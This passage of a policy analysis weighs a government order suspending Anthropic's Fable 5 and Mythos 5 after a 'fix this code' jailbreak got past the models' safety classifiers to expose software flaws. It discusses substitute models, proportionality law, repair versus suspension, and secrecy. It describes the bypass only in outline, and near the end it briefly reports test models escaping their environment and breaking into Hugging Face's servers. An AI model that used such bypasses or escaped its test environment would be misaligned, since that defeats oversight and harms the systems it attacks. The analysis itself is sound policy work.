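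Moussouris explains that the prompts worked because they were defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing code. She meant this as a defence of Fable 5, but it also suggests that the technique may not be limited to easy flaws. Kahn (2026) points out in *‘Fix this code’* that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the repairs to learn where the flaws are.

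On the other side, Anthropic says the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities. Kahn reaches the same conclusion because nothing in Moussouris's description shows Fable 5 chaining vulnerabilities into a complete attack by itself, as Mythos can. Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack, and the classifiers check later requests.

Testers could settle this fairly directly by picking hard tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, then trying them on Fable 5 with the bypass. If Fable 5 performed like Mythos 5, the bypass would expose abilities that weaker models lack. If it performed no better than Opus 4.8, Anthropic would be right. Amazon's researchers had already tried their prompts on Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, but they used easy flaws. Neither the company nor the government has published a test on hard ones.

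When the classifier Anthropic added as a repair blocks the technique, it passes the request to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities and wrote the same demonstration. A determined user can therefore still get nearly all of what Amazon demonstrated. The repair makes more sense as a way to withhold the exposed capability, which is whatever Fable 5 could do beyond Opus 4.8.

The argument that weaker models can already do the same thing also doesn't support keeping Mythos 5 available. According to Anthropic, no other model matches it, so an attacker who lost access would have no full substitute. The case for leaving it available has to rest on who was using it, which was a short list of organisations defending their own software.

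### Small gains and gradual creep

A stronger model that is only slightly faster or cheaper than its substitutes can still matter when many attackers use it. A gang with $100,000 can buy 100 attacks at $1,000 each, or 125 if a better model cuts the cost to $800. The withdrawal in the earlier example averts only 8 units of harm a month and leaves 92, but averting those 8 matters a lot if each unit is a hospital losing its computers for a day.

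This is a good reason to measure small differences between models, but those differences don't always favour the stronger one. AISI compared the costs of pairs of models on tasks that both solved every time. In one pair, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 a task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight Chinese model, cost $0.28. For easy work at a large scale, attackers who care about cost may already prefer the open models. The stronger model's advantage is mainly in difficult work, where the weaker ones fail.

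Comparing each model only with its predecessors can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If every new model adds 5 percent to the harm that was possible before, no single release looks alarming, but the possible harm more than doubles after fifteen releases. Anthropic's June statement made this kind of comparison when it described Fable 5's risks, after safeguards, as "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry", which could be true of every model in such a series.

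Leaving a model unrestricted because others can do the same thing also rewards companies for releasing second. The first company to release a model with a dangerous ability has no substitute to point to, but the next company can point to the first one's model. If two companies release similar models in the same week, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would achieve little.

The usual remedy is a fixed baseline. Officials could compare each new model with what was available on a set date, or cap total risk across the market. This is sensible for rules about future releases, since a rule can affect every developer. It is less useful for deciding whether to withdraw one model, because the effect of a withdrawal depends on what attackers can use today. If risk has doubled since a 2024 baseline, that is a good reason to restrict the whole class of models or invest in defence, but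 it doesn't make withdrawing one interchangeable model any more effective.

### Equal treatment

If two models give attackers the same help, fairness requires officials to treat them alike, but they could do that by restricting both or neither. Moussouris asked, "Will all the US based models be export controlled?" She meant this as a reason to lift the order, but an official who was worried enough could answer yes.

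That answer makes some sense. Suppose models A and B are equally useful to attackers, and either can replace the other. The invented figures below show monthly harm.

| What officials withdraw | Harm if only A and B have the ability | Harm if a downloadable model has it too |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 100 |
| A only | 92 | 92 |
| B only | 92 | 92 |
| Both A and B | 10 | 88 |

If only models A and B have the ability, withdrawing either one averts 8 units of harm, but withdrawing both averts 90. Officials who considered the models one at a time would wrongly conclude that they could do nothing useful. Officials should therefore work out the marginal risk of each model and of all the substitutes they can restrict, taken together.

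The last column shows why this usually won't justify an order like the one in June. Once a model with the same ability is available for download, withdrawing both closed models averts only 12 units. The government can't recall Kimi K2.7, and to remove the other models on Anthropic's list, it would have had to shut down most of the American industry's best products. It could more plausibly require the same safeguard on all the closed models, which would burden their users much less.

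Some attackers might still give up if only open models were left, because they would need to rent computing power or find a company that hosts the model. But this obstacle is fairly small, since AISI estimated that a full run of its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2. Safeguards wouldn't slow attackers down much either. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's tasks, but usually complied when the testers tried again.

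Withdrawing a model may also move some attacks from a service where the developer might notice them to open models, where it can't. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate misuse, and it can ban accounts. Nobody can do either when an attacker runs a model on their own computer.

In June officials restricted only Anthropic. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the order left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar help with finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that there may be good reasons to restrict the export of frontier models, but that these decisions need "clear rules and consistent standards". The administration's claim that other models were below Mythos's level would justify treating Anthropic differently if the order rested on Mythos-level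 abilities, but not if it rested on the behaviour in Amazon's report, which many models shared.

Equal treatment also depends on whether officials take safeguards into account when they compare models. Fable 5's underlying model is stronger than its rivals, but attackers can use only the abilities that its safeguards fail to block. In FAR.AI's tests, for example, Grok 4.5 was much easier to jailbreak than Fable 5. A somewhat weaker model with poor safeguards can therefore be more dangerous than a stronger one with good safeguards. If officials looked only at underlying ability, developers would also have less reason to spend money on safeguards.

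### The defenders' loss

According to iTnews, the signatories of the open letter called the order a "unilateral disarmament" of Western cyber defenders because attackers had plenty of alternatives. But if Kimi K2.7 is good enough for attackers, it is unclear why it isn't good enough for defenders.

Less capable models can probably do the task in Amazon's report. But the order removed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely, including their best abilities. Defenders with legitimate access to Mythos 5 lost something that no other model could replace, while most attackers had never had it. Many defenders also work for companies that may not allow them to send their code to a Chinese service, or that need time to approve a new model, while criminals have fewer such rules. So defenders probably lost more than attackers, although the argument is much stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, whose classifiers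 already blocked a lot of security work.

Milder measures can harm defenders too. Moussouris had warned that any attempt to repair the "fix this code" behaviour would weaken Fable 5 for defence. Anthropic then acknowledged that its new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. This harm is far smaller than that of a shutdown, but officials should consider it when they ask for a repair, especially if other models will still do what the repair blocks.

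### How existing law treats substitutes

American export law has long had a procedure for deciding whether a control is pointless because foreigners can buy the same thing elsewhere. Under 15 C.F.R. Part 768, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, a company can ask BIS for an assessment. The commerce secretary then has to decide whether a comparable item meets four criteria:

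- The country in question can actually get it.
- It comes from a source outside the United States.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
- It is of comparable quality, which includes its function, its performance and any other attribute that was a reason for the control.

If the item meets all four, the secretary must lift the national security control or approve the licence, unless the President overrides the finding. An override lasts six months, and the President can extend it by up to twelve more. In the meantime, the government must negotiate with the source country to end the foreign supply. If the talks fail, BIS must remove the licence requirement. If a company started the case, BIS must also publish the reasons for the override and an estimate of the economic impact.

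Of the eight models on Anthropic's list, only Kimi K2.7 would be relevant here, because it has a foreign source and the other seven are American. It would easily meet the criteria of access and quantity, since anyone can copy a file, but it would have more trouble with quality. Kimi K2.7 matched Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report, but the regulation requires comparing whole items, and Fable 5 is the better model overall. Anthropic could reply that the comparison should focus on the attributes that led to the control. That would help only if the control was about simple bug-finding, and Lutnick didn't say so in his letter. The regulation also allows BIS to free weaker items once it has freed a stronger one, but it doesn't allow BIS to free a stronger item because it has freed a weaker one.

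It isn't clear that Part 768 would bind the government in a case like this. It still relies on the Export Administration Act, which Congress largely replaced in 2018, and it lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as "controlled countries" alongside Russia and China. It is also slow, giving the secretary four months to decide on a company's request, while the whole June dispute lasted less than three weeks. Still, its basic approach is good. It lets a company raise the issue of substitutes, defines what counts as one, and lets the government temporarily keep a control despite available substitutes if it explains why.

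The statute behind the June order treats substitutes more loosely. When the government identifies emerging technologies to control, 50 U.S.C. 4817(a) requires it to "take into account" the technologies' development abroad and the effect of controls on their development in the United States, according to vLex's *Requirements to Identify and Control the Export of Emerging and Foundational Technologies*. According to PolicyRisk's summary, it must also consider whether controls would stop foreign access. Officials must consider these factors but can still impose a control when the factors weigh against it. Nothing public shows whether or how they considered Kimi K2.7 before the June order.

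Under Article 19 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), authorities decide whether a product presents a serious risk by assessing the nature of the hazard and how likely it is. They can't treat the availability of products with "a lesser degree of risk" as a ground for finding a serious risk, so a company doesn't have to withdraw its product merely because a competitor sells a safer one.

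The article covers safer alternatives, so it doesn't settle what happens when the alternatives are just as dangerous. But since the test depends on the product's own hazard, a company can't easily escape it by pointing to equally dangerous rival products. Article 14 helps with equal treatment by letting authorities demand information about other product models with the same technical characteristics, to find out how far a problem extends. The Commission mainly relies on its separate powers under the AI Act for general-purpose AI models, but it could usefully follow the same practice.

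The American test of foreign availability is used to judge whether a control will work, while the European test is used to judge whether a product is dangerous. An official who wants to withdraw an AI model to prevent misuse needs to know both.

### How soon a capability becomes shared

Even a unique ability doesn't stay unique for long. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measures how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding the first public closed model to reach its score on a general index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, up from 64 when its weights came out on 4 November. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

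Less than five months after Fable 5's launch, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on this index. By then Anthropic had released better models, but an order to keep Fable 5 offline because of its general abilities would have achieved very little.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, the best open model on its index of hacking ability, matched the closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but still "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

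If the six-to-seven-month lag holds, an open model with the hacking abilities of Mythos 5 would appear between early December 2026 and early January 2027. This is a rough guess, as AISI warned that its measurements don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that governments can no longer keep such abilities in friendly hands. That is probably right over a year or two, but a delay of a few months can be valuable. AISI calls the lag a window for defenders to prepare, and Project Glasswing is based on the same idea.

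The lag before an equivalent open model appears limits what a restriction can achieve. In the earlier invented example, withdrawing a model with no substitute averts 90 units of harm a month. If an equivalent open model appears after six months, the withdrawal then averts only 8 units a month. Over a full year it averts 588 units, 540 of them in the first half. The order should therefore end, or at least be reassessed, around the time other models have the same ability.

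Officials also waste a model's lead if they cut off defenders' access to it. The June shutdown used up about a tenth of a six-month lead while other developers kept working. A better order would have exempted vetted defenders from the start, as the government eventually did on 26 June.

### Questions an official could work through

1. What is the most that the bypass can unlock? Testers should try it on hard tasks and compare the results with the same model without safeguards. If it exposes abilities that no other model has, the existence of weaker models is no reason to hold back.
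2. Which other models give the same help, and at what cost, speed and success rate? Someone other than the developer should run the comparison, preferably on unpublished tasks.
3. Could the likely attackers get hold of those models and use them? If only experts could switch, withdrawing the restricted model may still stop many amateurs.
4. Can the government restrict the substitutes too? If they are all closed models within its reach, it should assess them as a group and consider a common safeguard. If one is available for download, restricting the rest will usually avert much less.
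5. How much harm would the measure avert after subtracting the harm from defenders losing the model? If the answer is close to zero or negative, officials should leave the model online and spend their effort on repairing the vulnerable systems.
6. When will open models probably have the same ability? An order that relies on the model being unique should expire by then, unless a new test shows that it still is.
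7. Would officials do the same if another company had made the model? They should write down the level of accessible ability that triggers the measure, then check every comparable model against it, including those from companies they get on with.

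## Choosing a measure in proportion to the risk

When a model adds danger that its substitutes don't, officials still have to choose among measures ranging from a request for information to permanent withdrawal. A measure that is too mild leaves people exposed, while one that is too severe can do more damage than the flaw. European courts handle such choices with the proportionality test. American courts don't use the test under that name, and no court ruled on the June order, but the test is a good way to judge what Commerce Secretary Lutnick did.

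### The four steps

*Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence* (Grimm, 2007) traces the proportionality test to late nineteenth-century Prussia, where administrative courts developed it to restrain police officers whose powers the law described only vaguely. Germany's Constitutional Court explained the test in detail in its 1958 Pharmacy Case, on the freedom to practise a profession. By 1963 the court was applying it to every fundamental freedom. Most European countries with judicial review then adopted it, as did the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice.

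*Balancing Competences* notes that the EU Treaty also requires the Union to use its powers proportionately. This requirement would apply if the European Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model.

In the UK Supreme Court's *Shvidler v Secretary of State for Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Affairs* (2025), a case about sanctions against Russia, the judges put the test as four questions:

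1. Legitimate aim: is the goal important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Suitability: is there a rational connection between the measure and the goal?
3. Necessity: could officials have used a less intrusive measure without compromising the goal?
4. Balance: does the measure strike a fair balance between the rights of the people it affects and the interests of the community?

Few measures fail on suitability, because even a slight contribution to the goal is enough. Grimm's example of one that did is a German hunting law that required falconers to pass a shooting test, although falconers hunt with birds, not guns.

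Under the necessity test, a German court asks only whether a milder measure would have worked as well, so a stronger measure can pass even if a milder one would have worked almost as well. Courts need the last step, balancing, for such cases. Grimm imagines a law that lets police shoot someone dead if there is no other way to stop that person destroying property. Protecting property is a legitimate aim, shooting achieves it, and by assumption nothing milder would. The law is still plainly wrong, but a court can reach that conclusion only by weighing life against property.

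Judges give governments some leeway on all four questions. In *Shvidler*, the UK Supreme Court said that a court must assess proportionality for itself, but gave ministers wide leeway on national security. Ministers answer to the public for the country's safety, and they have experts and secret information that judges lack. Judges can assess the effect on the people concerned without such help, so they have no special reason to defer to ministers on that question.

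Germany's Constitutional Court faced a similar problem in the 1978 Kalkar case, which concerned the risks of a new kind of nuclear plant. Because the evidence was thin, the judges left the decision to the legislature but required it to monitor the technology and amend the law if necessary. The same rule would be sensible for AI.

### The nearest American ideas

Jackson (2015) points out that American law contains parts of the proportionality test, though scholars often treat the United States as an outlier because its courts have not adopted the full test. One part is narrow tailoring, which requires a restriction to closely fit the harm it is meant to prevent. Another is the search for less restrictive alternatives.

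Both ideas are common in free speech cases. In *Schneider v. State* (1939), the Supreme Court struck down city bans on handing out leaflets in the street. The cities wanted to reduce litter, but the court thought they could do that by punishing people who dropped it. An official who can block a harmful use of a model faces a similar choice between stopping that use and closing the whole service.

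Valeska (2026) argues in *Intermediate Scrutiny as Proportionality Review in First Amendment Doctrine* that intermediate scrutiny, a middle level of review for speech restrictions, now often works like the European proportionality test. Under the general version, the government must show that a rule serves an important interest and doesn't burden "substantially more speech than necessary". Valeska examined 434 federal appeal decisions from 2006 to 2025 and found that challengers won about 40 percent of them, up from roughly 27 percent in an earlier study of 1983 to 2005. Judges increasingly wanted evidence and an explanation of why narrower options would fail.

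The trend could reverse. Valeska sees a return to deference in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), where the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose the American market. The government would surely have relied on that decision if anyone had challenged the June order as a restriction on speech.

*Strict Judicial Scrutiny* (Fallon, 2007), which examines the most demanding test that American courts apply, offers the most useful American idea for comparing a repair with a shutdown. Many rules reduce a risk without removing it. Fallon argues that courts should ask whether the benefits of such rules justify their burdens, given alternatives that restrict less but also achieve less. A repair is usually such an alternative, because it leaves the model online and some of the risk in place.

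### What the June order was for

Protecting hospitals, banks and power grids from cyberattacks is a legitimate aim, and so is keeping hacking tools away from hostile armies. But officials gave several aims, and each calls for a different measure. If they were worried about the jailbreak, the obvious measure was to fix it. If, as Lutnick wrote, they feared that foreign military intelligence would use the models, they needed better checks on customers. If they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, they could have asked Anthropic to cut off whichever partner had let the group in.

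A court would want the government to settle on its reasons early. In *Shvidler* the judges accepted that ministers may add reasons later, but recalled an earlier ruling that such reasons can call for closer scrutiny. A measure that fits its stated aim badly can also suggest a different motive. *Balancing Competences* describes checking officials' motives as one of the test's historic functions. If the June order fitted none of its stated aims, the suspicion that it was revenge for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would become more plausible, though an official acting in good faith can also write a bad order in haste.

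### Could a rule about nationality help?

Anyone who typed the right words could use the bypass, including American criminals, but Lutnick's order let Americans keep using Fable 5. According to Axios, Anthropic was already keeping its most advanced models from foreign adversaries. The order as written therefore mainly extended the restriction to people in allied countries and foreigners living in the United States.

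The order stopped people from using the bypass only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality and switched Fable 5 off for everyone. If the company could have checked reliably, the model would have stayed online for Americans with its flaw unrepaired.

The government can fairly reply that a wider bar reduces the risk of diversion to hostile armies. The order probably passes the suitability step, which requires only a slight contribution to the aim. But a rule that works mainly because the company can't apply it as written is a poor choice. The Atlantic Council makes the related criticism that export controls usually target a defined end use, such as developing a weapon, whereas this order covered every use of the models by every foreigner.

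Officials also restricted only Anthropic. The closest precedent for deciding whether that was rational is the UK Supreme Court's *Bank Mellat v Her Majesty's Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury had barred UK financial firms from dealing with Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, to hinder Iran's nuclear programme. The judges set the order aside by five votes to four. The majority found that singling out Bank Mellat was arbitrary, because the risk was inherent in banking and comparable banks posed the same one. The dissenting judges thought the Treasury had good reasons for not including all the other Iranian banks.

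If the bypass gave Fable 5's users only what GPT-5.5's users could get by asking, the June order has the same defect as the Treasury's. If officials were right that no other model matched Mythos and that the bypass gave access to Mythos's level of capability, the precedent doesn't help Anthropic.

### Milder measures

Officials could have left Fable 5 online and given Anthropic a deadline to fix it, as India did when it gave X 72 hours to deal with Grok's sexualised images. This would hardly have disrupted users, but attackers could have kept using the flaw until it was fixed. Security experts told the Financial Times, in a report carried by The Irish Times, that a fix would take weeks and that new jailbreaks might still appear afterwards.

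A temporary limit on cyber functions would have closed most of that gap. Fable 5 already passed many cybersecurity requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic could have widened this rule for a few weeks so that every request to review or repair code went to Opus 4.8. Programmers would have lost Fable 5 for much of their work, but people who used it for law, medicine or writing would have kept it. Anthropic might not have been able to build such a filter in a day, and users can disguise code as something else, but a filter can probably recognise code more easily than bad intentions.

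Closer monitoring would have helped less. Anthropic was already monitoring Fable 5 for misuse, though it could also have sent officials daily reports. Monitoring works best alongside a repair, because it catches misuse after it has started, and an attacker may need only one answer.

Officials could have limited who had access to Mythos 5. Anthropic knew its partners by name, so the government could have exempted trusted ones from the first day. Two weeks later it exempted a group of American organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as running and defending critical infrastructure. If officials distrusted a partner, they could have asked Anthropic to remove it, as the company had reportedly done with a telecoms firm weeks earlier. The worldwide bar on Mythos 5 is therefore the part of the order that most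 clearly fails the necessity step.

### The government's answer

Officials say they first made milder requests, which Anthropic refused. During one call, Treasury Secretary Bessent told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken the problem seriously and moved to fix it or pause access.

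This is a substantial argument. A voluntary pause would have been milder than the order even though customers would have lost the model either way. Anthropic could have ended the pause itself, its foreign engineers could have kept working on the repair, and nobody would have faced criminal penalties. If officials offered exactly that and Amodei turned it down, Anthropic bears much of the responsibility for what followed. But for the argument to show that the order was necessary, four things would have to be true:

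- Officials asked for something Anthropic could do. Herrera and Nolan report that the administration demanded that Anthropic either fix the jailbreak or remove the models, and that a 90-minute deadline followed. Nobody can train and test a new classifier in 90 minutes, so in practice the company could only remove them.
- Anthropic refused. The two sides contradict each other on this. Officials were "unmoved by Amodei's arguments" because they believed they had "proof", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. They may have taken a request for more time as a refusal.
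- The danger was too urgent to leave the model online during a repair. That depends on whether the bypass exposed abilities that weaker models lack, and no published test has settled this.
- Officials had no milder order available. When a company refuses a request, the government has a good reason to turn the request into an order. It doesn't yet have a reason to order something more severe.

The last condition is the hardest to meet. Anthropic apparently declined on 12 June to take the models down, but that doesn't show that a compulsory limit on code requests would have failed. Export law may have given Lutnick no quick way to order such a limit. But a severe measure isn't proportionate just because it is the only one available, so that would be a reason to give officials a better law.

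If Anthropic did refuse, its refusal was also brief. By Sunday 14 June its engineers were in Washington to work on the problem. The events of Friday afternoon might explain why officials issued the order, but officials needed a further reason to keep it in force for another two weeks.

### The classifier that ended the case

Fable 5 came back because of the new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases. The classifier also causes more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. Anthropic hasn't published how many, but even a low rate affects a lot of people because nearly all coding requests are harmless. If programmers send 10 million ordinary requests a day and the classifier wrongly flags one more in every 200, that makes 50,000 extra interruptions a day. Each interruption is minor because the programmer still gets an answer from Opus 4.8.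 CyberScoop expects the change to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defensive security work.

The classifier shows that a measure far milder than a shutdown could satisfy the government. Mid-June press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite reported that officials insisted on guardrails nobody could bypass. They settled for a classifier that blocks a particular technique, along with promises that, according to the Atlantic Council, included detecting security risks, coordinating on future models and reporting malicious activity. Once the classifier was ready, it was very hard to argue that Fable 5 had to stay offline.

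The suspension may still have been necessary on 12 June, because the classifier didn't exist then. Anthropic hasn't said when the classifier was finished, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 18 days were spent on the repair and how many on negotiation. The order may also have sped up the repair, since a company whose best product is offline will put its best people on the problem.

The 99 percent figure covers one jailbreak technique, so it does not mean that Fable 5 is 99 percent safe. The next jailbreak will probably use a different technique.

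The repair also doesn't explain why Mythos 5 could return. Officials must have decided that limited access and Anthropic's promises were enough, and they could have considered both on the first day.

### What the order cost

The shutdown did limited harm to most customers because Anthropic's other models stayed available. A typical user had to use Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 for two and a half weeks. Companies that had already built products on Fable 5, such as Legion LegalTech, were harmed more.

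The order cut defenders off from Mythos 5 but left attackers with access to weaker models. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine" in a demonstration that same week. If he is right, attackers could still carry out ransomware attacks with the models the order left available.

Among the allies, the European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the order ended it. Anthropic had filed to go public shortly before the order, after investors valued it at $965 billion, so even a short suspension could have been very expensive.

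Some harms could outlast the order. Security experts told Axios that developers who fear punishment may remove abilities that defenders rely on. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". Companies find it harder to plan when they can't predict what will trigger an order. These effects are hard to measure, but officials should count them among the harms of a suspension, because a repair through normal channels would hardly cause them.

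These losses have to be weighed against the attacks that the order prevented. If the bypass gave users only what Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.7 could do, the order probably prevented very few attacks, and the losses clearly outweighed the benefit. If it gave users Mythos-level abilities, preventing even one attack on a hospital network could have outweighed two and a half weeks of inconvenience.

### Comparing a repair with a suspension

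The choice of measure can depend heavily on whether other models share the capability. In the earlier example, which uses invented figures, withdrawing a model averts 8 units of harm a month if attackers have good substitutes and 90 if they have none. Suppose also that suspending the model for a month does 20 units of harm to users and defenders, while repairing it does them 1 unit of harm a month through false alarms.

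| Capability | Measure | Harm averted | Cost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with other models | Repair | 7 | 1 | 6 |
| Shared with other models | Suspension | 8 | 20 | −12 |
| Unique to this model | Repair | 60 | 1 | 59 |
| Unique to this model | Suspension | 90 | 20 | 70 |

For a shared capability, a suspension averts one more unit of harm than a repair but causes 19 more units of loss. Suspending the model is therefore worse than repairing it, and also worse than leaving it alone. For a unique capability, a suspension averts 30 more units of harm than a repair for the same 19 units of additional loss, so it is justified.

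The suspension passes the strict necessity step in both cases because the repair always prevents slightly less harm. An official who stopped at that step would suspend the model every time. To distinguish the two cases, the official must also weigh the suspension's extra benefit against its extra burden, as courts do in the last step.

In practice, officials have to decide before they know which case they are in. Let p be the probability that the capability is unique. On average, a suspension then averts 8 + 82p units a month and a repair averts 7 + 53p. After subtracting the costs, the suspension is better than the repair only if

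8 + 82p − 20 > 7 + 53p − 1

which means that p must be above 18/29, or about 62 percent.

That comparison assumes that the repair is ready. Until it is, the alternative to a suspension is a model with an open flaw, and officials need much less certainty. The suspension is then worthwhile if 8 + 82p is more than 20, so p only has to be above 12/82, or about 15 percent. The two thresholds together give a simple plan:

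| Probability that the capability is unique | Until the repair is ready | Once the repair is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15 percent | Leave the model online | Install the repair |
| 15 to 62 percent | Suspend the model | Install the repair and restore the model |
| Above 62 percent | Suspend the model | Keep the model suspended |

A short suspension is the right first step in the middle row. Officials aren't sure enough to justify keeping the model offline permanently, but they have too much reason for concern to leave it available while engineers work. If further tests move the probability into another row, officials should change the measure accordingly.

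The benefit of a suspension also depends on how long the repair takes. At a probability of 30 percent, a suspension gains 12.6 units a month compared with leaving the flaw open. That is only about 1.3 units if the repair takes 3 days, and about 7.6 if it takes 18. If any suspension, however short, also causes 3 units of disruption because customers have to switch tools and then switch back, the three-day suspension is no longer worthwhile, but the eighteen-day one still is. When a repair is only days away, it can therefore be better to leave the model online and watch it closely, unless attackers are already using the flaw.

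The threshold for suspension changes again if a crude filter is available. Suppose Anthropic could have sent all code requests to Opus 4.8 almost at once, and that this would have averted as much harm as the eventual repair but cost 5 units a month instead of 1. Officials should then compare the suspension with the filter rather than with leaving the flaw open. The suspension is better only if p is above 14/29, or about 48 percent, instead of 15 percent. Before suspending a model, officials should therefore ask the developer what it could block by the next morning.

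These numbers are invented and can't show which decision was right in June, but they help identify what officials needed to know. Given the evidence officials had on 12 June, a 15 percent chance that the bypass exposed something unique was a plausible estimate. If Anthropic really had no quick way to limit code requests, a short suspension of Fable 5 was defensible.

The case weakened over the following days, as Anthropic argued that less capable models could do the same thing and its engineers worked with government researchers. By then, officials could have run the test on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do. If they ran it and found something alarming, they had good reason to keep Fable 5 offline until the classifier was ready. If they never ran it, they kept the model offline without knowing which row of the table applied.

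## Published reasons, notice and appeal

Outsiders can't tell whether officials ever ran that test. The government didn't publish Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June letter, its reasons or its evidence, so most of what the public knows comes from Anthropic and from leaks. Some secrecy was justified, since a full account of a working jailbreak would teach people how to use it. But a good reason to withhold one piece of information often doesn't justify withholding the rest.

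### Four kinds of transparency

| What officials disclose | What it is for | What they can keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria, published in advance | Companies can plan, and anyone can check later whether officials treated rivals alike | The test questions, because developers could train their models to pass them |
| Reasons, given to the company with the order | The company can repair the fault or dispute the finding | Intelligence sources |
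| Evidence, open to outside checking | Someone with no stake in the result can find mistakes | Working prompts and attack code, from everyone except the checkers |
| A public account afterwards | Congress, voters and other developers can judge the decision and learn from it | Flaws that nobody has repaired yet, and the names of victims |

Published criteria do the most to prevent favouritism, because officials commit to a standard before they know which companies will fail to meet it. The Atlantic Council proposes that the criteria define which capabilities trigger a review, how severe a flaw must be to count as an emergency rather than a bug to patch, how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal. Officials could publish all of this and still keep the tests secret.

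The company needs the most detail, before anyone else gets it. Its engineers can't block a prompt they haven't seen, and showing it to them rarely helps an attacker. The main exception is secret information about the company itself. For example, if officials suspect that one of its employees or customers works for a foreign government, they may have to tell the company less until they have investigated.

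A public account can wait until the flaw is fixed, but the delay needn't be long. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had published their own analysis of some 1,300 transcripts. Protect Democracy cites this example in its *Complaint* (2026), which began the non-profit's lawsuit over government secrecy about AI.

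### Challenging evidence that stays secret

Officials can often write a summary that leaves out the dangerous details but gives the developer specific claims to answer. A hypothetical summary might read, "Researchers got the model to write code that exploits a software flaw. A second team repeated this in 14 of 20 attempts. No other model we tried did it." An attacker would learn almost nothing from this, but the developer could dispute the count or name a model that the testers missed.

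American courts have required something similar. *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014) arose after the President ordered a Chinese-owned company to give up wind farms near a Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington held that the company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, but not to see the classified evidence. Anthropic could have cited this case in June, since the main evidence was a report by a private company, Amazon, and was presumably unclassified. But a court would first have had to accept that the export order took away a comparable property right.

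Where a summary isn't enough, a reviewer with a security clearance can examine the secret evidence on behalf of the excluded party. British courts use lawyers called special advocates, who see the secret material and argue against the government. They normally can't discuss the material with the person they represent, so it is hard for them to spot a false claim that only that person could recognise. In an AI case the reviewer would also need engineering skills, because the dispute may be about whether a prompt works. Anthropic has supplied models to the Pentagon and presumably employs people with clearances, so officials could have shown some of them the evidence directly.

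A judge can also hear the secret part of a case in private. This protects the information, but the government may ask for secrecy it doesn't need. In the Bank Mellat case in 2013, the UK Supreme Court held a closed session at the Treasury's request to read a secret judgment. Lord Neuberger, the court's president, wrote afterwards that there had been no point in reading it. A judge in a closed hearing should therefore be able to release any information that turns out to be harmless.

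### How the June order measures up

No published criteria existed on 12 June, so neither Anthropic nor its competitors could have looked up which kind of jailbreak would lead to an order.

Anthropic did get some reasons. Amodei spoke to senior officials three times that day, and Amazon had told Anthropic about the flaw before telling the government. Anthropic therefore knew roughly what the complaint was, so the lack of detail in Lutnick's letter was less unfair than it first looks. But the letter was about foreign military intelligence, and nothing suggests that officials explained that concern on the phone. Spoken reasons also leave no record, and the two sides still disagree about whether officials asked for a repair, a pause or a withdrawal, which a one-page written request would have settled.

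Keeping the evidence secret made even less sense. Anthropic already had Amazon's report and showed it to an outside expert, Katie Moussouris, who soon described the technique publicly. The NSA may have had good reasons to hide how it tests models, but it could still have given Anthropic its result in writing, with the number of attempts and successes.

The public explanation was the weakest part of this restriction. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, explains many of its restrictions in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, but it negotiated the end of this one privately. The Atlantic Council points out that this leaves the next company without guidance. Anthropic published its own list of commitments, but outsiders can't check whether the list is complete. Just Security suggests that Commerce could publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would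 remove it and the likelihood that other models have similar weaknesses. Officials could have described all three without revealing a usable prompt.

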